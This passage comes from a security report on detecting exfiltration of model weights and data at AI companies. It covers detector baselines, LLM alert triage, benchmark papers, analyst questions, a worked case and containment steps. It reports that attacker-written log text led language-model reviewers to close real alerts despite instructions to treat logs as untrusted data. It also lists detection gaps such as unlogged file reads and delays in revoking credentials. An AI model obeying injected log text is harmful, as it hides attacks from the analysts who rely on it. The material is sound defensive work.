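Every detector that worked within the budget missed three of the simplest thefts. In two of them, a service read whole tables from one of the company's two database systems. In the third, the volume of data copied between the company's sites rose to several times its usual level. Each theft was visible in only one log, so the detectors had no other signals to combine it with. The existing baselines measured volume in other logs, but not in these three.

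Canale then added the missing baselines. The database baselines tracked the number of rows each principal read from each table in each hour of the day. The baselines for copying between sites tracked the number of bytes in every ten-minute period, also by hour of the day.

The time of day matters because nightly backups distort the daily average. Suppose a company normally copies 1 GB between two sites every ten minutes, but 30 GB every ten minutes during a nightly backup that lasts three and a half hours. The baselines take the logarithm of each amount and calculate how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) it is from the average. The backup is 2.4 standard deviations above the whole-day average, while a theft that raises afternoon copying to 8 GB is only 1.3 above it. Any threshold low enough to catch the theft will therefore also flag the backup every night. The theft is obvious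 if it is compared only with other afternoons, when the amount stays close to 1 GB.

With hourly baselines, the linked detector found 29 of the 39 thefts and raised no extra false alarms. It caught 22 of the 25 database thefts and 7 of the 14 copying spikes. Canale also tried baselines that ignored the hour. These missed 12 of the 14 spikes and raised ten false alarms, all for nightly backups.

Both versions found 22 of the database thefts, so using the hour of day helped only with detecting copying between sites. A 36-hour test was unlikely to show more benefit, since it includes each hour of the day at most twice. Real companies also have weekly and monthly routines, such as a large archive job every Sunday, and a baseline would need a much longer history to include them.

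Canale wrote these baselines after seeing which thefts the detectors had missed. The gap was easy to close once noticed, but the result does not show that the same baselines would catch a different kind of theft. A company may have similar gaps without knowing it. On AWS, such baselines would need records of individual file reads, which CloudTrail omits by default.

### Language models as alert reviewers

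Some companies now use a language model to sort alerts before a person reads them, as Hugging Face did before its July 2026 intrusion. Canale tested two of Google's models for this, Gemini 4 and a smaller, cheaper Gemini model. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's job, usual hours and on-call status. It could close the alert as harmless or leave it for an analyst.

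The models cut false alarms by about 90 per cent, from 33 a day to about three, but they also closed real alerts. The detector had found 39 of 73 attacks. The smaller model closed every alert for 17 of those 39 (44 per cent), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31 per cent), so analysts would never have heard of those attacks. A company that measured only the drop in false alarms would overlook these misses.

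Canale then limited which alerts the models could close. Under the first set of rules, a model could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90 per cent and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that the smaller model had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

The full system used the linked detector and sent the most severe alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated companies, it found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which lost none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. This perfect result was partly luck, because when Canale generated three more simulated companies, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

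The system also relied on each attack producing several alerts. In the first three companies, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of real attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. A bulk read that appears in only one log may produce a single alert, and if the model closes that alert by mistake, the system misses the read.

A low false-alarm count can be misleading. Canale trained a small model for the job, and in the same system one version left only 2.2 false alarms a day, fewer than Gemini 4, but lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. That version also gave 90 per cent confidence for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped it from closing an alert. A version with twice as much training on labelled examples lost none of the 25 attacks but left 10.2 false alarms a day.

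Attackers can influence some of the text that ends up in logs, and Canale found that such text could cause a model to close a real alert, even when the model was instructed to treat log text as untrusted data. In the full system, these attempts didn't hide any of the seven attacks tested, because each attack had at least one alert that stayed open. The sample is small, but the result supports basing the limits on things an attacker can't write, such as the risk score.

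Letting a model act on its own verdicts was faster but less reliable. In another simulation, automatic responses contained 17 attacks, typically within 9 minutes, while human reviewers contained 32, typically within 29 minutes. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day disrupted legitimate work. Responding 20 minutes sooner could decide whether a 13-minute theft succeeds, so automatic action may be worth the errors for a few very clear alarms.

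### Models that investigate after an alarm

Language models may be more useful for a narrower job, identifying stolen files from the logs of a machine already under suspicion. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2025 on 51 scenarios. They recorded 25 on their own machines and took the other 26 from a large public dataset made for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The logs record what each program read, wrote or connected to.

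In seven scenarios, models had to name the stolen file and the time it left the machine. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both found all seven thefts, but GPT-5 raised three false alarms and Gemini raised 37. On the more general task of deciding whether an alert was real, the models wrongly flagged 0 to 86 per cent of the harmless log extracts from the researchers' machines and 8 to 80 per cent of those from the DARPA data.

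GPT-5's three false alarms amount to about 0.02 per cent of the log lines it read. All three came from the researchers' own recordings, which cover only 104 minutes for this task. At that rate, a model reading one machine's logs all day would raise about 40 false alarms. GPT-5 raised none on the DARPA data, but those extracts total only eight minutes. Anand and colleagues designed the test for investigations that start from an existing alert, and the results do not support running the models continuously.

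After the researchers wrote new instructions that described common methods of theft and listed harmless files to ignore, the F1 score of the smaller GPT-5 mini on the theft task rose from 12 to 62 per cent. They based the new instructions partly on false alarms in their own recordings, so the results on those recordings may be somewhat inflated.

Anand and colleagues also examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files and tasks. For example, they treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as strong evidence of an attack. In some explanations, the models also cited a large amount of activity in a short time. Both tendencies would cause false alarms at an AI company, where research scripts have strange names and a training job reads a huge amount of data within minutes. The researchers themselves found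 four of the 19 ambiguous and would have needed to know more about the organisation to decide.

*Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on normal work that can be mistaken for a fault or attack. Its benchmark has 1,252 cases, each with seven and a half minutes of logs and readings of processor, memory, disk and network use. The cases cover 28 kinds of fault or attack, including data theft and cryptocurrency mining, and 16 kinds of such normal work, including a nightly backup that uploads a database to another site.

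When the researchers gave six language models the readings and logs, the models raised an alarm on 63 per cent of the normal cases. The researchers then had one model examine the readings, another examine the logs, and a third decide whether the logs gave an innocent explanation for the readings. This cut the false-positive rate to 17 per cent. Fixed rules that checked the verdict against a description of each attack reduced it to 13 per cent, with a recall of 93 per cent.

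Looking for an innocent explanation is sensible, and human analysts do it too, but the test makes it easier than it would be in practice. A language model generated the data, and the harmless backups come with log entries from the backup program. In the paper's example of a theft, the logs show somebody opening the computer's password file, then retrieving more than 1.5 million rows of credit card details. An employee who copies model weights with normal permissions would leave nothing so obvious. The checking rules also cover the same list of attacks as the test, and the paper doesn't report results for data theft separately.

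### File transfers through an anonymity network

In *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks*, Muntaka, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise exfiltration from the timing and size of traffic on I2P, which, like Tor, hides who is communicating with whom. They used records of 184,548 connections from controlled networks.

The first classifier separated I2P from ordinary traffic with 99.96 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged only 2 of 32,318 ordinary connections. The second distinguished exfiltration from other I2P traffic with 91 per cent accuracy. It detected 93 per cent of the connections labelled as exfiltration and wrongly flagged 12.6 per cent of the others.

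However, the data contains no known thefts. Muntaka and colleagues labelled all file transfers and file sharing as exfiltration and all web browsing as legitimate, so the second classifier distinguishes file transfers from browsing. Under these labels, a researcher downloading a public dataset through I2P would count as exfiltrating data. The data also excludes email and chat, so the test doesn't cover the theft of a small file by email. The "exfiltration" label applies to 68 per cent of the connections, so a program that gave every connection that label would have been right 68 per cent of the time.

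The first classifier is more useful to most companies because, as with Tor, few have a legitimate reason to use I2P. But its 2 errors in 32,318 connections amount to about 62 per million. If ten connections in a million used I2P, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

### New attack types and real logs

Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after finalizing the detection rules, to test the detectors on attacks that nobody had prepared for. The full system found 88 per cent of the familiar attacks but only 17 per cent of the new ones.

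The three bulk thefts account for part of this fall, since they were among the new types and the system had no baseline for them. Without them, the system found 14 of 54 new attacks (26 per cent). That is still a steep drop, so a security team that tests its alarms only on known attacks will greatly overestimate their recall.

The detectors also did badly on real records. Canale ran them on 1.05 billion login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected over 58 days that included an authorised exercise in which testers played the attackers. Baselines found 37 per cent of the testers' activity but raised 32,000 false alarms a day, because legitimate users constantly log in to machines they haven't used before. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the detectors produced only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 cases.

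These records contain only logins, so they don't test theft detection directly, but they do show how a method that combines signals performs with only one kind of log. Results were a little better on a second set of real records, from a single computer in another DARPA project. The linked detector found all three labelled attacks within about two and a half minutes, but with 109 false alarms a day. No detector found any of them within the budget of ten false alarms a day.

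The simulation's limits matter because the simulated and real results differ. One person designed the simulated company, the attacks and the detectors. Every system in the company keeps logs, and the events carry the identifiers needed to link them. Most companies can't expect logs this complete. When Canale removed the logs from the machines that run the company's services, the rarity-weighted detector's recall fell from 72 to 28 per cent. Canale therefore describes the positive results as best cases, and has published the code so that others can check them.

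### Precision outside the test data

All these tests contain far more attacks than a real company would face. In one of Canale's simulated companies, the full system had a precision of 97 per cent, but the two-day simulations averaged about 49 attacks a day on 200 employees. If a real company suffered two attacks a year and the system performed as well as it did in the first three simulations, it would find one or two of them and raise about 2,100 false alarms.

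Detection is harder at larger scale. When Canale multiplied the number of employees and the traffic by ten, recall within the budget fell from 62 to 32 per cent for one of the better detectors, because each attack was ranked against ten times as much legitimate activity for the same ten places. Computing costs hardly mattered, at less than $0.0003 per million events for every detector.

The table applies Bayes' rule to the other three tests, assuming that one event in 5,000 is an attack.

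| Test | Attacks in the test data | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, models with fixed rules | Just over half of cases | 93% | 12.9% | 0.14% |
| Anand and colleagues, GPT-5 judging alerts on DARPA data | 5 of 15 scenarios | 100% | 8.3% | 0.24% |
| Muntaka and colleagues, second classifier | 68% of connections | 93% | 12.6% | 0.15% |

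These figures are probably too pessimistic for the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, because its normal cases are designed to look suspicious and most ordinary activity in practice is easier to dismiss. But even if its false-positive rate were ten times lower, only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

The same models would do much better on events that another detector had already flagged. In the earlier example of GPU launches, about one alarm in 54 was real. If a reviewer with the error rates of Zou and colleagues' system checked those alarms, about one in eight of the alarms it kept would be real, but it would wrongly dismiss 7 per cent of the real ones. As before, this calculation holds only if the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the first detector's.

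## How a security team separates an alarm from ordinary machine-learning work

An analyst who receives an alarm has to find out whether somebody approved the activity. Cloud logs alone can't show this, because they record commands and traffic but not approvals. The table lists common look-alikes for each of the four signals, the fact that separates each look-alike from an attack, and where to find that fact.

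| Signal | Usual innocent cause | What separates it from an attack | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected GPU launch | A new project's first GPU launch | An approved job with an owner and a budget, entered before the launch | Job register; API log |
| Unexpected GPU launch | A scheduler moving an interrupted job to another region | The same job was running elsewhere until the interruption | Scheduler's records; API log |
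| Short-lived credential | An automated pipeline that builds or tests software | A real build started just before, and the role ran its usual commands | Pipeline's build history; API log |
| Short-lived credential | An engineer going through several roles to reach another account | The chain starts with that engineer's login and follows a familiar route | API logs of both accounts |
| Large encrypted upload to an unfamiliar destination | Publishing a model | Approval to release that exact file, from an account the company controls | Release record; log of file reads |
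| Large encrypted upload to an unfamiliar destination | Moving a checkpoint between clouds | The company pays for the receiving account, and the file has arrived there | Second provider's bill and storage log |
| Sustained transfer from a system holding sensitive data | A backup | The usual role, hour and receiving account, and a finished backup of that size | Backup program's log; flow log |

Many of these facts are in the company's own records, so a company that keeps no list of jobs has to ask around to identify a new project's first launch. None of these facts is proof on its own. A thief who took over the backup program would have its usual role and could wait for its usual hour, so only the receiving account would look wrong.

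The case in the second row is more common than it may sound. SkyPilot's *Managed Jobs* describes a free tool that searches regions and clouds for spot instances and restarts an interrupted job wherever it finds them. SkyPilot also restarts jobs after GPU failures and crashes. A job can move overnight to a region the company has never used, and the engineer who submitted it may not know.

### The order of questions

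An analyst can work through the same five questions for any of the four signals:

1. Which principal acted, from where, and by what chain of credentials?
2. Is there a registered job, with an owner and a budget?
3. What data did the principal read just before?
4. Who controls the account that received the data?
5. Does the volume match a known file?

These questions are in the order an analyst can answer them. The analyst can answer the first two as soon as a machine launches, before any data has left, but can't give a final answer to the last until the transfer ends.

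The identity field in the API log names the principal that made the call, but that may be an AWS service. AWS's *EC2 Fleet prerequisites* describes a role that launches machines on a customer's behalf, and the log will show that role instead of the person who requested the machines. AWS fills in a field called invokedBy when one of its services made the call. An entry in that field doesn't rule out an intrusion, because the intruder in the mining campaign also used AWS's automatic scaling service, so the analyst has to find out who set the service up.

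Intruders also use misleading names. AWS's incident responders have seen them create a role called AWSServiceRoIeforSupport, with a capital I in place of the l in "Role", so that it looks like one of AWS's own. They have also seen a user named HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS, which is the text AWS puts in the log when somebody mistypes a user name at sign-in, so an investigator might assume that AWS had removed the real name.

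If the principal is a role, the analyst next looks for the person or program behind it. The easiest way is to check the source identity, a field that a company can set when an employee logs in. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that the value stays the same when one role assumes another, and that nobody can change it during the session. Without it, the analyst has to trace the credentials back to a login. AWS issues a credential with its own ID each time somebody assumes a role, so the analyst finds the command that produced the ID, checks which credential was used to run it, and repeats the search until reaching the login. When a role in one account is used to assume a role in another, AWS logs the step in both accounts.

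An alarm on role chaining is useful only if it ignores routine chains. The rule in detection.fyi's *AWS STS Role Chaining* alerts the first time one role assumes another but not when that pair recurs, so a deployment pipeline would trigger it once, on its first day.

To answer the second question, the analyst compares the launch with the company's register of jobs. The register should have an entry that predates the launch and matches the number and type of machines. If there is no entry, the analyst asks the likely owner, preferably by telephone, since a thief who has an employee's login may also be reading that employee's messages. In the AWS case where somebody used a web server's credential to call an AI model, the customer confirmed that the server had no business reason to use such models, which the logs alone could not have established.

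Asking the owner about the activity is riskier when the owner is the suspect. Linwei Ding copied stolen files to his own computer after Google interviewed him. If the activity points to an insider, the team should save the evidence and restrict access to the data before it talks to the employee.

The third question depends on logs of individual file reads, which the company may not have switched on. A thief can also copy the whole disk instead of opening the files in place. Y-Security's *DET0449 Detection Strategy for Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure* (2025), a copy of guidance from the ATT&CK catalogue, describes a rapid sequence in which someone copies a disk, launches a new machine and attaches the copy to it. The storage log would then contain no unusual reads, but the API log would include the disk copy. An engineer testing whether a backup can be restored would produce the same sequence.

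The fourth question is whose account receives the data, because a thief and a customer can use the same storage service. If an intruder on a company machine uploads data with the intruder's own credentials to the intruder's own AWS storage, the company's ordinary API log doesn't record it, since neither the credentials nor the storage belongs to the company. An optional log that AWS introduced in 2025 closes part of this gap. It records commands sent to certain AWS services through the company's private connections, regardless of whose credentials they use, without decrypting the traffic. Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events for AWS VPC* notes that when AWS refuses an outsider's command, the entry includes the account number and network address but not the full identity or the software used. The account number is enough to answer this question, because the company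 can check whether the account is its own or a partner's.

If the data went to a different cloud provider, the analyst may have only a network address and perhaps a host name. The quickest way to check whether the destination account belongs to the company may then be to ask the finance department, which knows which cloud accounts the company pays for.

The team can use the answer to the fifth question to identify what data left. Flow logs count all the bytes in each packet, including addresses and other overhead, so the total for a legitimate transfer should be slightly larger than the file. A much larger total means that something else left too, or that the upload failed and started again. A smaller total may mean only that somebody compressed the file.

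### A worked case

The following case is invented. An AI company trains models in two AWS regions. At 02:10 one p5.48xlarge GPU machine launches in a third region that the company has never used. The company's quotas allow the launch because it raised them in several regions months ago in case its usual regions ran out of GPUs. At 02:50 the machine starts sending data at 1 gigabit per second to a storage account that has never appeared in the company's logs. By 04:23 it has sent 700 GB.

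Before any investigation, the probability of theft is about 5 per cent. This figure comes from the earlier example, in which one launch in 5,000 was unauthorised, the launch alarm had a likelihood ratio of 95, and an upload to an unfamiliar destination had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 among launches that had already set off an alarm.

In the innocent version, the scheduler's role launched the machine from the scheduler's usual address. An engineer had registered the job the previous afternoon. The job was to load a checkpoint, run a short test and copy the checkpoint to a second cloud provider, where the company had reserved GPUs for the next stage of training. Neither of the usual regions had a free machine, so the scheduler tried a third. The machine read only that project's checkpoint, and the receiving account was the company's own, opened the week before.

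In the theft version, the launch command came from an outside hosting company and used a temporary credential that AWS had issued to a web server. Nobody had registered a job. The machine read the weights of an unreleased model, which the web server's role had never opened, and nobody at the victim company recognised the account that received the data.

The table multiplies the odds of theft by a likelihood ratio for each answer. All the ratios are illustrative.

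| After checking | Innocent version: ratio | Innocent version: probability of theft | Theft version: ratio | Theft version: probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two alarms only | – | 4.8% | – | 4.8% |
| Principal and location | 1/4 | 1.3% | 10 | 34% |
| Job register | 1/8 | 0.16% | 4.5 | 70% |
| Data read beforehand | 1/2 | 0.08% | 10 | 96% |
| Receiving account | 1/20 | 0.004% | 4 | 99% |
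| Volume | 1 | 0.004% | 1 | 99% |

The ratios for the job register are based on assumed match rates of 80 per cent for legitimate launches and 10 per cent for thefts. A theft can have a matching entry if an insider has registered a false job or a thief has reused a real one. Finding an entry therefore divides the odds of theft by 8 (80 ÷ 10), and finding none multiplies them by 4.5 (90 ÷ 20). As before, each ratio must be the one for cases with the same earlier answers.

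In both versions, the upload's volume matches a known 700 GB file. A checkpoint of a model with 50 billion parameters is that size at 14 bytes per parameter, and so are the finished weights of a model with 350 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. The volume has a ratio of 1 in both versions because, once the analyst knows that the machine read a 700 GB file, an upload of that size is expected whether or not it was authorised. The match is useful for establishing what the company has lost.

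The final figures are only rough estimates. If the four other ratios were each too strong by a factor of two, the odds would be off by a factor of 16. The probability would then be 0.06 per cent in the innocent version and 85 per cent in the theft version, and the company would probably make the same decisions. A thief who has taken over the scheduler, registers jobs and uses the company's own account at the second provider is a more serious problem, because the answers would all be the same as in the innocent version.

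The order of the questions doesn't change the final probability, but it affects how much data leaves. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief takes 7.5 GB a minute. An analyst who has answered the first two questions by 03:10 is 70 per cent sure, and 150 GB has gone. If the analyst waits to be 99 per cent sure, the upload may end while they are still looking for the owner of the receiving account.

It would be better not to wait for the upload. The log entry for the launch should arrive at about 02:15. With the launch alarm alone, the probability starts at 1.9 per cent, and the first two answers raise it to 46 per cent. The team then has 35 minutes before the upload begins.

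### Making legitimate work recognisable

In the worked case, a missing register entry was fairly weak evidence because a fifth of legitimate launches had no entry either. If the company cut that share to 2 per cent, a missing entry would multiply the odds by 45 instead of 4.5. In the theft version, the analyst would then reach a probability of 96 per cent at the second question. Better record-keeping can therefore improve an alarm as much as a better detector can.

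A useful entry gives the owner, the budget, the number and type of machines, the regions where the job may run, the data it will read, and the destination and rough size of its output. At a company with 10,000 GPU launches a year, filling in a five-minute form for each one would take 833 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Researchers would also start to enter whatever got them through the form fastest. A scheduler already has most of the details and can fill them in, so the easiest arrangement is to let researchers start GPUs only through the scheduler. This is less flexible, because a researcher who wants to try something for ten minutes on a single machine has to go through the scheduler too.

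A tag is a label on a machine that can hold the job's register number. The launch command includes the tag, so the analyst can go straight from the API log to the job's entry in the register. But anybody who can launch a machine can write a tag, so the company has to check that the number exists and that the details match.

A thief whose stolen login gives access to the register can also register jobs. Requiring a second person's approval would make this harder, but doing so for every job would be too burdensome for a research team. Requiring it only for unusual requests, such as a new receiving account, keeps the burden small.

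A list of approved upload destinations works best when it names accounts rather than services. AWS describes how an employee could set up storage in a personal AWS account that accepts uploads made with work credentials. A list that approved all AWS storage would allow those uploads. AWS lets a company block its users and roles from using resources outside its organisation, and set a similar rule on its private network connections to AWS. The second rule is needed because the first doesn't affect an intruder who brings outside credentials. Neither rule covers uploads to another provider over the open internet, so the company needs a firewall to block those.

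These rules also block legitimate work until someone writes exceptions. SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, keeps ready-made models in storage that AWS owns, so a strict rule would block them. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* lists software packages and public data collections as also needing exceptions. For a partner's storage, AWS's sample rule checks the partner's account number as well as the storage container's name. If the partner deletes the container, a stranger could create a new one with the same name, and a rule that checked only the name would allow it.

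If a ban on network destinations lacks an exception that a researcher needs, the researcher's job fails, possibly in the middle of the night. A company could start with an alarm instead of a ban, see which destinations its teams use, and block the rest later. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that keeping a map of authorised data flows can make detection of malicious ones more accurate.

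Separate accounts reduce the ordinary work that an alarm must filter out. A company might keep its finished weights in one account where nobody can launch a GPU, run experiments in a second, and serve customers from a third. A GPU launch in the first account or a training job in the third would be a much clearer sign of misuse than in an account everybody shares. The drawback is that researchers have to switch between accounts and copy data, and a team can't use spare quota from another account. The separation also produces many more chains of roles, which are ordinary activity that can look like an attack.

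AI agents need separate roles for the same reason, although AWS warns that developers often let a coding agent use their own credentials. Agents can use AWS services through servers that AWS runs, and AWS automatically marks every command sent this way as an agent's. The caller can't fake this mark. But an agent that can run ordinary commands on a computer can bypass these servers, so a command without the mark didn't necessarily come from a human. If the agent has a role that only it uses, the analyst can tell its commands from the developer's whichever route it takes.

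### Choosing a response

An analyst rarely has time to reach certainty, so the choice of response should depend on the harm it would do if the work turned out to be legitimate. Let C be that harm, B the loss that the response would prevent if the activity were a theft, and p the probability of theft. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when

p > C ÷ (C + B)

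Suppose stopping the upload would prevent a loss of $1 million. If blocking the destination would waste $1,000 in engineer time and idle machine time, it is worth doing at any probability of theft above 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the suspicious machine is one of 500 in a training run. At $55.04 an hour per machine, the run costs about $27,500 an hour. If stopping it would lose four hours of work, that would waste about $110,000 and raise the threshold to 10 per cent. In the worked case, the two alarms alone would justify blocking the destination but not stopping such a run.

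B shrinks as the data leaves, so blocking the upload after it has finished has no benefit. A block can also fail, because each of the four main responses has gaps.

| Response | What it can miss | Harm if the work was legitimate | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the destination | Connections already open; other destinations | One transfer fails and has to be repeated | Remove the block |
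| Suspend the credential | Other credentials, including long-lived keys | Everyone using the role may lose access and unsaved work | Users log in again or the team lifts the ban |
| Isolate the machine | Other machines; credentials the thief has copied | The machine's job stops, perhaps with a whole training run | Restore the saved network settings |
| Stop the run | Stolen credentials; data already sent | The run loses all work since its last checkpoint | Restart from the checkpoint |

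Changing a machine's firewall rules to block a destination may not stop an upload that is already under way. AWS's *Source containment* warns that a change to a security group, its name for a set of such rules, doesn't close connections that the firewall is already tracking. Banning the receiving account through AWS's permission rules should stop the upload partway through, because AWS checks permissions on every request and a program sends a very large file to AWS storage in many separate requests. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, a policy change may take a few minutes to take effect. At the rate in the worked case, another 20 or 30 GB could leave in that time.

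Blocking an entire storage service would be much more disruptive than blocking one account, since the company's own training jobs probably use the same service.

Suspending a credential can be the broadest of the four. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that cancels every current session of a role. If 50 researchers share the role, all 50 lose access. The cancellation covers only sessions that started before the button was pressed or within about 30 seconds afterwards, so anyone who can still assume the role, including the thief, can start a new session. The team therefore also has to block the thief's access to the role. AWS doesn't let customers cancel sessions of the special roles that belong to its own services.

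Disabling the employee's company login isn't enough either. In an example from AWS, an employee assumes a role at 8 a.m. with a 12-hour session. The company disables the login at 9, but the session still works until 8 p.m. A company that records source identities can block that one person across all the roles in a chain without interrupting anyone else, including the 49 other researchers in the earlier example. That is a good reason to set up the source identity field before an incident.

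AWS supplies a ready-made script for isolating a machine. It saves the machine's firewall rules, can copy the disk, and then moves the machine to a group that allows only the traffic the team has specified. Before that move, it briefly puts the machine in a group that accepts all incoming traffic, probably to cut connections that would survive a direct change. During that time the machine is more exposed than before. AWS warns that the script can disrupt other work and may fail to restore the old settings.

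Isolating one machine in a large training run may disrupt the run as much as stopping every machine, because the others wait for its results. How much work the run loses depends on its checkpoints. SkyPilot restarts an interrupted job from the beginning unless researchers write code to save checkpoints and resume from them. Even if a research team writes this code mainly to use cheap spot instances, the code also makes it much easier for the security team to stop a suspicious job.

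NIST recommends agreeing on the criteria for such choices in advance. An on-call analyst could be allowed to block one destination without asking anyone, but have to ask a research manager before stopping a major run. The manager needs a time limit for responding, as in OpenAI's new procedure, or the upload may finish before they answer.

### Preserving the evidence

Stopping a machine erases its memory, which may hold the thief's programs and the keys that encrypted the upload. It can also erase the fast temporary disks built into many GPU machines, which an ordinary disk image doesn't include. It is usually safest to isolate the machine while it is running, copy its memory and disks, and then shut it down. AWS's *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2* can do much of this automatically, but it works on machines that the company already manages through another AWS tool, which may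 not include one that a thief launched.

The team should store the copies where the suspect can't reach them. AWS's *Cyber forensics* recommends a separate account, with automated collection so that few people handle the evidence. For each copy, the team should record who made it and when, and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, so that others can later check that the copy is the same. The team should preserve logs the same way, because some expire and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete others.

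Not every case needs the full procedure a court would expect. NIST notes that most malware incidents never lead to prosecution, but it still counts the data as evidence and advises teams to weigh the chance of prosecution against the cost of storage. It also advises restricting access to case records, which may name employees who did nothing wrong. If an insider acted maliciously, the team should notify human resources.

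Investigators sometimes leave an intruder active to see what they do next. NIST warns that the intruder may gain more access in the meantime, and says to consult the legal department first. When 7.5 GB of model weights are leaving every minute, watching could reveal little that would justify the loss.

The team should keep a short record even of alarms it closes as harmless, including the answer that settled each one. Without these records, nobody can calculate the alarm's precision or measure the likelihood ratios that were invented for the worked case. The records also help if an alarm later turns out to have been real.

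### Testing with harmless launches

A team can test its launch alarm by setting it off, for instance with Stratus Red Team, the testing tool mentioned earlier. The cheapest test is to try to launch a machine using a role that lacks permission. AWS refuses the command, so the test costs nothing, but the attempt still appears in the API log. If only successful launches trigger the alarm, the team has to start a real machine, preferably a small one with a timer that deletes it after a few minutes.

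The same tool can simulate a data theft. In one test that Datadog describes, it creates a disk, copies it and shares the copy with a fictitious outside AWS account. The disk is created for the test, so no company data is at risk. To test an upload alarm, a team can send a file of random numbers to an account that the company owns but has left off its approved list.

AWS describes an exercise in which an authorised and an unauthorised user both try to reach the same storage, and the team then searches the log for the denied attempt. An authorised user is worth including in any drill, because a team that rehearses only attacks will learn to treat every alarm as an attack. A better drill also includes a properly registered job that launches at an odd hour in a new region, and counts blocking that job as a failure.

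A contributor to Stratus Red Team, interviewed by Datadog, uses it to check for known attacks that no alarm covers and to confirm that existing alarms still work. Neither use tests the analysts, so a full drill should also record how long the analyst took to answer each of the five questions and which answers were missing. If the analyst could not find out who owned the receiving account, the company needs another log.

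The team needs to test its responses as well as its alarms. By default, AWS's isolation script lists its steps without carrying them out. That is a sensible first test, but it can't show whether isolation would stop an upload already in progress. To find out, the team can start a long upload of random data from a test machine, isolate the machine and watch the traffic.

Good results in drills are weaker evidence than they appear. If an alarm catches ten simulated launches out of ten, its true recall for launches of that kind could be as low as 74 per cent, because a detector with that recall would catch all ten about one time in 20. The result also doesn't show how well the alarm detects other methods of attack. Most teams will do well on a weekday morning, when the engineers who can explain a strange job are at their desks, so at least one drill should start at a time like 02:10 on a Sunday.
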